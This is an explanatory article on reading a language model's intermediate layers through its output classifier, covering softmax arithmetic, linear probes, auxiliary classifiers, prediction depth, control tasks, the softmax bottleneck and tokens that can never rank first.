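# The Logit Lens and Its Successors: Reading a Language Model's Layers as Classifiers over Its Vocabulary

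## Background: a language model as a classifier over tokens

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Most large language models today are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. The last operation is an ordinary classifier, which scores every word and word piece in a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied that classifier to earlier layers and called the method the "logit lens". Other researchers have since built corrected versions, which also reuse the parts of the model's final step.

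### Tokens and the vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, the model's fixed list of tokens. In English the cuts mostly follow word boundaries, often with a space attached to the word, and a capitalised word can be a different token from the same word in lower case. In other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, where *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three. Because the vocabulary has no single entry for *Energieinhalt*, the model has to make three predictions in a row to produce it.

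### Layers and the residual stream

The network uses each token's number to look up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. In many designs it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Each layer holds one vector per position, called the hidden state at that layer and position. All of a model's hidden states have the same length, which ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to more than ten thousand in the largest.

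A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, and it is the only part of the network that moves anything between positions. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector of the same length and adds it on:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

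The feed-forward part takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. The final hidden state equals the original embedding plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; layers affect one another by adding vectors to it and computing linear functions of what it holds. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

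The stream represents different things at different layers. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position starts out as a representation of the token "is". *Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that by the final layer this vector usually represents the token that should come next.

### From hidden state to probabilities

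The final step of the model fits in two lines:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

probabilities = softmax(logits)

Here h is the hidden state at one position after the last layer, and norm is the final normalisation. In its classic form, layer normalisation, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Models such as Llama 2 use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In the usual modern design, each part of a layer normalises its own input but leaves the stream unchanged, so the network needs one extra normalisation at the end. The length of h does not affect the result, because doubling every entry of h also doubles the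 standard deviation, so norm(2h) equals norm(h).

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's class vector. To get a token's score, or logit, the model takes the dot product of the class vector and the normalised hidden state, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Some papers, such as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), write hidden states as rows and transpose the matrix, which makes the class vector a column but doesn't change the arithmetic. Some models also add a bias, one constant per token. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives the output layer from a probabilistic model of token sequences, and the derivation produces such a term, equal to the logarithm of the token's probability under a baseline distribution.

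Many models reuse the embedding matrix as W_U, which is called weight tying. Even so, unembedding does not undo embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows another. For example, "Barack" should lead to "Obama" rather than back to "Barack".

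These matrices are large. The small transformer in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a hidden state of about 768 numbers, so its W_U has about 38 million weights. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Transformers* gives a vocabulary of 128,000 and a hidden state of 16,384, or about two billion weights. Both models have many more classes than dimensions, which limits the sets of scores the layer can produce.

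Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

where z_i is the logit of token i.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens: Paris, Rome, the, and blue. After the prompt "The capital of France is", the final hidden state at the last position is h = (1.5, 0.5). If the unembedding vector for Paris is (2, 0), then its logit, leaving out the normalisation, is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3. We compute the logits of the other tokens in the same way, using their own unembedding vectors.

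| Token | Class vector | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| the | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| blue | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 5.41 |

The exponentials add up to 30.33, and dividing each of them by that total gives the probabilities.

The example omits normalisation because h has only two coordinates. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would turn almost any such vector into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the example would no longer work. RMSNorm without its learned scale would have a smaller effect, dividing h by about 1.12, which shrinks the logits but keeps their order. Elhage and colleagues also omit normalisation from their simplified models, reasoning that neighbouring weights can absorb it up to a variable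 scaling.

### Training: the next token as the correct class

The last column of the table shows the quantity that training reduces, the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token)

If the training text continues with "Paris", the loss is −log 0.66, or 0.41 with natural logarithms. If it continues with "blue", the loss is 5.41. Training averages the loss over all positions and adjusts all the network's weights slightly to lower that average.

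The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. If Paris is correct, the slopes are −0.34 for Paris, 0.24 for Rome, 0.09 for "the" and 0.004 for blue. A training step therefore pushes the logit of Paris up and the other three down. It pushes down hardest on Rome, the most probable competitor, and barely at all on blue, which already had very little probability. Backpropagation then carries this signal through W_U and the normalisation into every layer below.

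### How it differs from an image classifier

A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes ends in the same way, with a final hidden state, a matrix with 1,000 rows, a softmax, and usually a cross-entropy loss against the correct label. Calvin University's lab exercise *Logits in Causal Language Models* describes a language model as a "token-by-token classification model".

A language model differs from a typical classifier in its number of classes and in how often it classifies. Spreading probability evenly over 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9, while spreading it evenly over 128,000 tokens gives about 11.8. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of constructions for transformers, describes classification set-ups that use only the last output vector, whereas a language model turns the vector at every position into a distribution over the vocabulary. Llama 3 trained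 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so one pass through such a sequence makes thousands of separate classifications, each based on the text up to that point. To generate text, the system uses only the distribution at the last position. It picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The most important difference for reading a model's output is that text often has several acceptable continuations. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Each training text contains only one continuation, but across many texts the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A top probability of 0.44 may therefore be exactly right for a language model, though it would suggest a poor image classifier if the input were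 a clear photograph of a dog.

The toy example has the same ambiguity. "The" ranks third and is grammatical, since the sentence could continue with "the largest city in the country". "Rome" ranks higher but would make the sentence false. A high score means that a token is a likely continuation according to the model, but the score alone does not distinguish a true answer from a near miss or a grammatical alternative.

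### Reading the scores

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential e^(z_i) by e^c, and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Logits of 13, 12, 11 and 8 therefore yield the same probabilities as 3, 2, 1 and −2, so Paris's logit of 3 doesn't determine its probability without the other logits. Multiplying the logits, however, does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 6, 4, 2 and −4 keeps the order but raises the probability of Paris from 0.66 to 0.87.

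Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, it is often clearest to report the difference between two logits. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The logit for Paris is 1 higher than the logit for Rome, so Paris is e (about 2.7) times as probable as Rome. It is 5 higher than the logit for blue, so Paris is about 148 times as probable as blue. Changing the logits of other tokens does not affect these ratios.

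A token's probability, unlike its logit, depends on the logits of the other tokens. If the logit of Rome rose from 2 to 4 while that of Paris stayed at 3, the probability of Paris would drop from 0.66 to 0.26. A token's probability can therefore fall because its own logit fell or because another token's logit rose.

A token's rank is an even cruder measure, because it doesn't show how far apart the tokens are. The first and second tokens may be almost equally probable, or their probabilities may differ by a factor of a thousand. But rank is easy to read, and it is useful in a large vocabulary, where a token ranked tenth out of 128,000 has clearly received some support even if its probability is tiny.

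Two further measures describe the distribution as a whole. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −(sum of p_i · log p_i over all tokens)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, with a maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.86, and the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.21. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, once the model has added "all" to the text, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, and the entropy falls to 0.71. Low entropy means that the prediction is concentrated, whether or not it is correct.

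KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of p_i · log(p_i / q_i) over all tokens

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Let P be the toy output and Q the even distribution with 0.25 on each token, which a hidden state of (0, 0) would produce. KL(P‖Q) is 0.53, while KL(Q‖P) is 1.03. Most of the larger figure comes from blue, which has a probability of 0.25 under Q and almost zero under P. KL divergence becomes large when a token that is likely under the first distribution has almost no probability under the second, so a reported value means little unless the order is clear.

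If P is the true distribution of continuations and Q is the model's output, the average training loss is the cross-entropy, H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Training can reduce only the KL term, because the entropy H(P) is a property of the language. If people actually continued "So long and thanks for" with the frequencies in the example, even a perfect model would have an average loss of 1.21 at that position.

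### Before the last layer

The final step can be applied to any hidden state in the residual stream, because they all have the same length and can be multiplied by W_U. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where transformers store facts, describes the procedure as multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, sorting the scores, and reading off the top tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same softmax formula as before, with the hidden state of an earlier layer in place of the last one.

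The classifier can be applied before the last layer, but the result may not be meaningful. There is some reason to expect that it will be, because the stream is a running sum, and a contribution towards Paris from a middle layer will still be there at the end if no later layer cancels it. But the loss is computed only from the last layer's output, so it doesn't directly require a middle layer's hidden state to resemble a prediction. Elhage and colleagues also found that the embedding and unembedding matrices they analysed were both concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves most of the stream free for information that layers pass to one another and that would barely affect W_U's output.

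## Classifiers attached to the layers of image networks, 2014 to 2021

Researchers attached classifiers to the inner layers of image networks several years before nostalgebraist applied a language model's final step to its earlier layers. They first used these classifiers to help train the networks, and from 2016 they also used them to measure what each layer of a trained network contained. Most of these networks were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel.

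### Auxiliary classifiers

GoogLeNet, a Google-led entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with a network 22 layers deep. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, were concerned that the training signal would not travel back effectively through so many layers. Shallower networks already did well on the task, which suggested to them that the middle layers hold features that separate the classes. They therefore attached two small auxiliary classifiers to the middle of the network, compared their predictions with the same label, and added their losses to the main one at a reduced weight:

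total loss = final loss + 0.3 · (first auxiliary loss + second auxiliary loss)

The lower layers then received a training signal from a nearby classifier as well as from the distant final one. The team removed both auxiliary classifiers after training.

Lee and colleagues took the idea further at about the same time in "Deeply-Supervised Nets". According to *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015), they put a support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between classes, on every hidden layer. They trained the network to minimise the sum of the final loss and the hidden layers' "companion" losses.

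The benefit was small. *Interflow* (2021) puts GoogLeNet's gain from its auxiliary classifiers at about 0.5% in test accuracy and notes that one would have done almost as well as two. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which develops the same design, also casts doubt on the original explanation that the classifiers strengthen the training signal. That should have sped up early training, but the networks with and without them progressed almost identically until late in training, when the network with them pulled slightly ahead. The paper argues that they act as regularisers, reducing overfitting. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers to the hidden layers of very deep networks may lower their accuracy.

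The technique is still used under the name "deep supervision". *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022) lists uses in object detection and in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Its drawback as a way of studying networks is that the auxiliary loss changes the layers below it, so the accuracy of an auxiliary classifier doesn't show what those layers would have contained without that loss.

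### Linear classifier probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, removed this influence. They trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the hidden states of each layer and blocked its training signal from reaching the network. For layer k the probe computes

probabilities = softmax(W_k h_k + b_k)

where h_k is the hidden state, W_k has one row of weights per class, and b_k has one constant per class. Each layer has its own W_k and b_k, which training fits to the correct labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. This training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima in which a probe could get stuck. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

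A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer is computed from the one before, so it can't contain more information about the label than that layer did. A probe on the later layer may still do better, because the network has rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a person who needs to be warned about a lion. A printout of hexadecimal digits contains more information than a picture of the lion, but the person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

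Their first test used a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Before any training, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Random layers can make classes easier to separate, so a good probe score doesn't prove that a layer has learned anything. After training, the error fell at almost every step through the network.

The second network was ResNet-50, a pretrained ImageNet classifier with 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number to keep the probes small. The table gives the probe error on validation images at selected points.

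| Position | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| After block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| After block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| After block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error rises only once, by 0.01 at block 8. Some of the overall improvement may come from the probes, since the deeper ones have more inputs. But between blocks 8 and 13 the number of channels stays the same and the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51, so the extra channels can't explain the whole trend.

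Probes on Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, gave a similar result. Each probe used 1,000 randomly chosen features, which made the probes equal in size, though 1,000 features were a much larger share of some layers than of others. The steady improvement is notable because the training loss does not require it.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they had built with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, which the final loss alone would not have revealed.

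### A new classifier or the network's own

A probe learns new class vectors for every layer. The alternative is to reuse the network's final classifier, often called its head, without training anything. A small change to the earlier example with Paris and Rome shows that the two methods can classify the same hidden state differently.

The final hidden state in that example was (1.5, 0.5). Suppose a middle layer always stores the two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.5, 1.5), and a later layer swaps them back. A probe trained on many of these middle-layer states could learn class vectors with their coordinates swapped as well.

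| Token | Model's class vector | Logit from the reused head | Probe's class vector | Logit from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | 3 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| the | (0, 2) | 3 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| blue | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The probe recovers the final logits exactly, while the reused head ranks "the" first and Paris third. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the middle layer contains the information but not yet in the coordinates that the output layer uses. A reused head can therefore do poorly on a layer that contains the information, and a probe can do well even if the layer doesn't resemble the output.

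Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the correct class rather than the class that the network would eventually choose, so a probe can be right about an image that the network gets wrong. Researchers can also train probes on labels for another property, such as whether a photograph was taken outdoors, whereas a reused head can only score the network's existing classes.

### The reused head in residual image networks

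The head fits an earlier layer only if that layer has the same dimensions as the last one. Residual networks keep the same dimensions over long stretches of blocks. Within such a stretch, block j adds a vector F_j(h_j) to the hidden state h_j, as a transformer layer does.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, asked whether successive blocks build new representations or gradually improve one prediction. They began with an approximation. If every block from i onwards makes only a small change, the final loss is roughly

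loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + sum of F_j(h_j) · (slope of the loss at h_j), for j from i to L − 1

Here h_L is the last hidden state, and loss(h_i) is the loss from applying the final classifier directly to the earlier state h_i. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it encourages each block to add a vector that points against the slope. In the toy example, with Paris as the correct token, the slope at the final hidden state is about (−0.44, 0.42). A block that adds a small multiple of (0.44, −0.42) would raise the logit of Paris, lower that of "the", and reduce the loss.

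They tested the idea on four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. On average, the blocks' outputs pointed against the slope, most clearly in the higher blocks. The approximation also suits those blocks best, because they change the hidden state least. In two of the networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as the state it received, and removing the first few blocks ruined the predictions. Removing most of the higher blocks made little difference.

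For the direct test, the team placed the network's own classifier, consisting of a normalisation step, an averaging step and the final matrix, after individual blocks and measured its accuracy on validation images. Three of the networks change the dimensions of their hidden states, so the test could cover only their last stage. In ResNet-110, that stage contains 18 of the 54 blocks. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block in all four networks, and the pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

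The team then looked at which images the last five blocks of ResNet-110 affected. These blocks barely changed overall accuracy, but they often corrected "borderline" images, whose predictions would become correct or incorrect if the probability shifted by less than 10%. In doing so, they increased the loss on images that were already classified correctly. On test images, the overall loss rose after the last block.

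Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks mainly build representations and higher blocks mainly refine them. Results from the reused head support the claim about higher blocks better than the claim about lower blocks, because the head could not be applied to the lower blocks of the three networks that change dimensions. Transformers, including the later vision transformers, don't have this restriction because their hidden states have the same length at every layer.

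### Early answers in Shallow-Deep Networks

Average accuracy can rise with depth even while later layers misclassify some images that earlier layers classified correctly. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) studied this in *Shallow-Deep Networks* by following individual images through the layers. They attached six internal classifiers to standard image networks, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. Each classifier consisted of a pooling step, which shrinks the layer's output, and one linear layer.

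They sometimes froze the network and trained only the internal classifiers, which made these effectively probes. Other times they trained the network and the classifiers together, as with auxiliary classifiers. Joint training often improved the final accuracy, but only the frozen version shows what happens inside an existing network.

They mainly studied VGG-16, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The frozen network classified 59% of the test images correctly. The first internal classifier was already right on 24% of the images. These tended to show typical views of an object, while images that only later classifiers got right more often showed the object partly hidden or at an unusual scale.

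The extra layers led to errors on another group of images. The final classifier was wrong on 41% of the images. On 16% of all images, it was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right, which the paper calls the destructive effect of "overthinking". Counting an image as correct if any of the seven classifiers gets it right gives a "cumulative accuracy" of 75%. The first internal classifier was the only one to get 46 of the images right. One of these showed a banana, which it identified apparently from the overall shape. The final classifier answered "ice cream", and a heat map linked that answer to details such as the banana's exposed tip.

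The 75% figure is an upper limit that no real system could reach without knowing the labels. If seven classifiers make different mistakes, at least one of them will be correct on more images than a single classifier would be, even if some of the correct answers are lucky. Because the internal classifiers are trained separately, a correct early answer shows that the information was available to a linear classifier, but not that the network had settled on that answer and then changed it.

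A practical system has to decide when to stop without seeing the label. Kaya and colleagues stopped as soon as an internal classifier gave its top class a probability above a chosen threshold. With the frozen VGG-16, the best accuracy from this rule was 60.4%, against 58.6% for the full network. Early stopping recovered less than 2 of the 16 points, partly because the internal classifiers had low confidence on the images that the full network misclassified. It did more to reduce computation. With joint training, the networks could match or nearly match their original accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using half the computation. Early exit remains in use, and later researchers applied it to language models.

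The clearest case of a late change came from a network that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such images, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. Stopping early raised accuracy on these images to 84%.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which the prediction for each image settles. At each layer they used a k-nearest-neighbours classifier instead of a trained probe. They stored the hidden states of the training images, found the 30 nearest to a new image's hidden state, and took the most common label among them.

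The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the nearest-neighbour label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching at every later layer. Suppose the final answer is "bird", and the labels from layer 0 (the input) onwards are frog, bird, plane, bird, bird, bird. The prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the label at layer 2 is different. The definition uses the network's answer, not the true label, so wrong predictions also have a depth.

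The experiments covered three kinds of network and four image datasets, with 250 networks trained for each combination on different random subsets of the data. Average depth followed the apparent difficulty of the tasks: it was lowest for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Images with a low depth were also easier in several other respects:

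- Networks trained on different subsets agreed more often about their class.
- The predictions were more likely to be correct.
- The networks reached their final answer on them earlier in training.
- The gap between the two highest logits was larger, with a correlation of −0.70 between depth and the logarithm of that gap for one network on CIFAR-10.

A network can settle on a wrong answer in its early layers, as tended to happen with birds in flight against a blue sky, which were classified as aeroplanes. Baldock and colleagues distinguished such cases by comparing an image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. The flying birds had a low depth when held out but a high depth in training, where the network had to learn a label that didn't fit their appearance. Mislabelled images showed the same pattern.

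Images with the opposite pattern, a high depth when held out and a low depth in training, resembled both their own class and another one. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, the full network was right 25% of the time, and the nearest-neighbour method at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. The high accuracy at layer 4 is due in large part to how the images were chosen. A low depth in training means that the early layers already placed the image near others with its true label, so selecting images this way requires knowing their labels.

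The team expected prediction depth to carry over to other tasks but tested it only on images. Later work on the tuned lens tested it on language models. The team chose nearest neighbours because of a weakness they had found in logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated the training images perfectly after the first convolution, long before the images of each class had formed clusters.

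### Control tasks

If a probe can fit its training data almost anywhere in a network, its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Alain and Bengio had warned that a probe with too many features could overfit. In research on language, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem.

They studied ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word received a random label that stayed the same wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

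selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Making its hidden layer much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

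Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers, as the results for three sets of hidden states show.

| Source of hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

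Probes on ELMo's first layer predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, which barely outperform probes on an untrained network. But the second layer's probes have higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself, a strong clue to its part of speech, is easier to identify from the first layer, so probes on the second must rely more on information ELMo has drawn from context.

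A high selectivity score means that the real labels were much easier for a probe to learn than random ones, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. A score can be low even when the information is present, because a flexible probe can memorise labels and still read a real property of the hidden state. Simple probes also miss some information. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, an MLP reached 92.3% and a simpler, bilinear probe 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's results depend on its own ability as well as on the hidden states it is given.

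Other researchers disputed the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives a word such as "love" one fixed label, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the labels, which makes the task unlike language. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which turns probing into a prompting task, scored 74.48% on the control labels. This made it appear the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due entirely to the probe, since the hidden states may already contain what is needed to learn them.

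*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects the difficulty of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. Probes remain a standard tool, and researchers are still concerned about what probes learn. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), for example, cites Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

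A reused head avoids this particular problem because it has no new weights that could learn the task. Its scores depend on how the hidden state lines up with the network's existing class vectors.

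## The output layer as a set of class vectors, 2017 to 2026

A reused classifier compares a hidden state with the model's class vectors, so its scores depend on how those vectors are positioned relative to one another. An image classifier often has more dimensions than classes, which means its class vectors can be linearly independent. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its class vectors can't all be linearly independent, and the scores of different tokens constrain one another.

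The toy example shows this. For any hidden state (a, b), the logits are 2a for Paris, a + b for Rome, 2b for "the" and −a − b for blue. Rome's logit is always the average of the logits for Paris and "the", and blue's is always the negative of Rome's.

### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out the general limit. Take N contexts and a model with hidden size d and V tokens. Stack the final hidden states as the rows of a matrix H, with N rows and d columns. The logits for all the contexts are then

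L = H · W_Uᵀ

where W_Uᵀ is the unembedding matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Every row of L is a combination of the same d vectors, so the rank of L is at most d, however many contexts there are and however powerful the earlier layers may be. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, the model must get at least one context wrong. Yang and his co-authors named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

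In the toy example, the limit prevents the model from splitting the probability evenly between Paris and "the". If those two tokens have equal logits, Rome has the same logit, so each of the three gets about a third of the probability.

Yang and colleagues conjectured that natural language has a high rank, because small changes in context shift the likely continuations in many different ways. Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, computes a distribution from each of several hidden states and averages the probabilities. In the toy example, the hidden state (3, −3) puts almost all the probability on Paris, and (−3, 3) puts almost all of it on "the". Averaging the two distributions gives Paris and "the" nearly half each and leaves Rome with less than 0.01.

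They tested the idea on recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. On Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary softmax with 400 dimensions produced log-probabilities of rank 400. A mixture of softmaxes with 280 dimensions reached rank 9,981 and lowered test perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss, from 57.3 to 54.4. Mixing the hidden states before a single softmax left the rank at 280 and helped less. The mixture of softmaxes did not improve models that predict single characters, which have too few classes for rank to be a constraint. These last two results support the explanation based on rank, although a mixture changes more about a model than its rank. The mixture also made training two to three times slower in most settings.

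Most transformers still use a single softmax. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the high-rank conjecture on the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. He took about 84,000 strings from the data, counted which tokens followed each one, and fitted logits of rank 2,560 directly to those counts, with no network to produce the hidden states. The fit came much closer to the counts than even the largest trained models did, so the rank limit can't explain most of those models' errors on this sample. But training involved about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would be as good with many more contexts.

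### Tokens that can never rank first

Rome's class vector, (1, 1), is the midpoint between (2, 0) for Paris and (0, 2) for "the", so Rome's logit is always the average of the other two. An average can't exceed both of the numbers it comes from, so Rome can at best tie for first place, and its probability can never exceed one third. Even after "The capital of Italy is", no computation in the earlier layers could make Rome the sole top choice. The same restriction applies to a readout that uses W_U at an earlier layer. Lengthening Rome's vector to (1.5, 1.5) would remove the restriction. A hidden state of (1, 1) would then give Rome a logit of 3 and Paris and "the" a logit of 2 each.

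The general condition involves the convex hull of the other class vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to one. If a token's vector w_t is such an average, its logit is the same average of the other tokens' logits:

w_t · h = sum of α_i (w_i · h) ≤ the largest w_i · h

Here α_i is the weight on token i. If a token's vector lies strictly inside the hull, then for every nonzero hidden state at least one other token has a higher logit. This assumes the layer has no bias, since a large enough bias could give the inside token the highest logit.

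Demeter and colleagues identified the problem in language models in 2020, in "Stolen Probability". According to Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, they found evidence of it in small recurrent models, but the effect began to fade as the hidden size approached 200. Their search method was also approximate. Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that allows for a bias. For a token t, it looks for a hidden state h that satisfies

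(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

where b_i is the bias of token i. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds such a state or proves that none exists. A faster search first clears most of the vocabulary.

The test found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems, including "erecti", which appeared mainly in misspellings and rare clinical terms. Grivas and his co-authors expected little effect on translation quality because a model could usually spell the same text with other tokens.

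The problem is less likely in high dimensions because more of the class vectors are corners of the hull. With 10,000 random class vectors, Grivas and his co-authors expected no affected tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. The models they tested are small by current standards. A larger hidden size should leave even fewer tokens affected, but a larger vocabulary may contain more of the rare tokens that were most often affected.

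The limit on which tokens can rank first is part of a wider limit on how all the tokens can be ordered. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but four class vectors in two dimensions can produce at most 12 of them. The toy layer produces only eight, because Paris, Rome and "the" all change places at the same boundary.

These limits matter less when only part of the distribution has to be right. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, if the class vectors are spaced around a circle, each one is a corner of their convex hull. A hidden state pointing towards one of these vectors ranks its token first, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability towards one.

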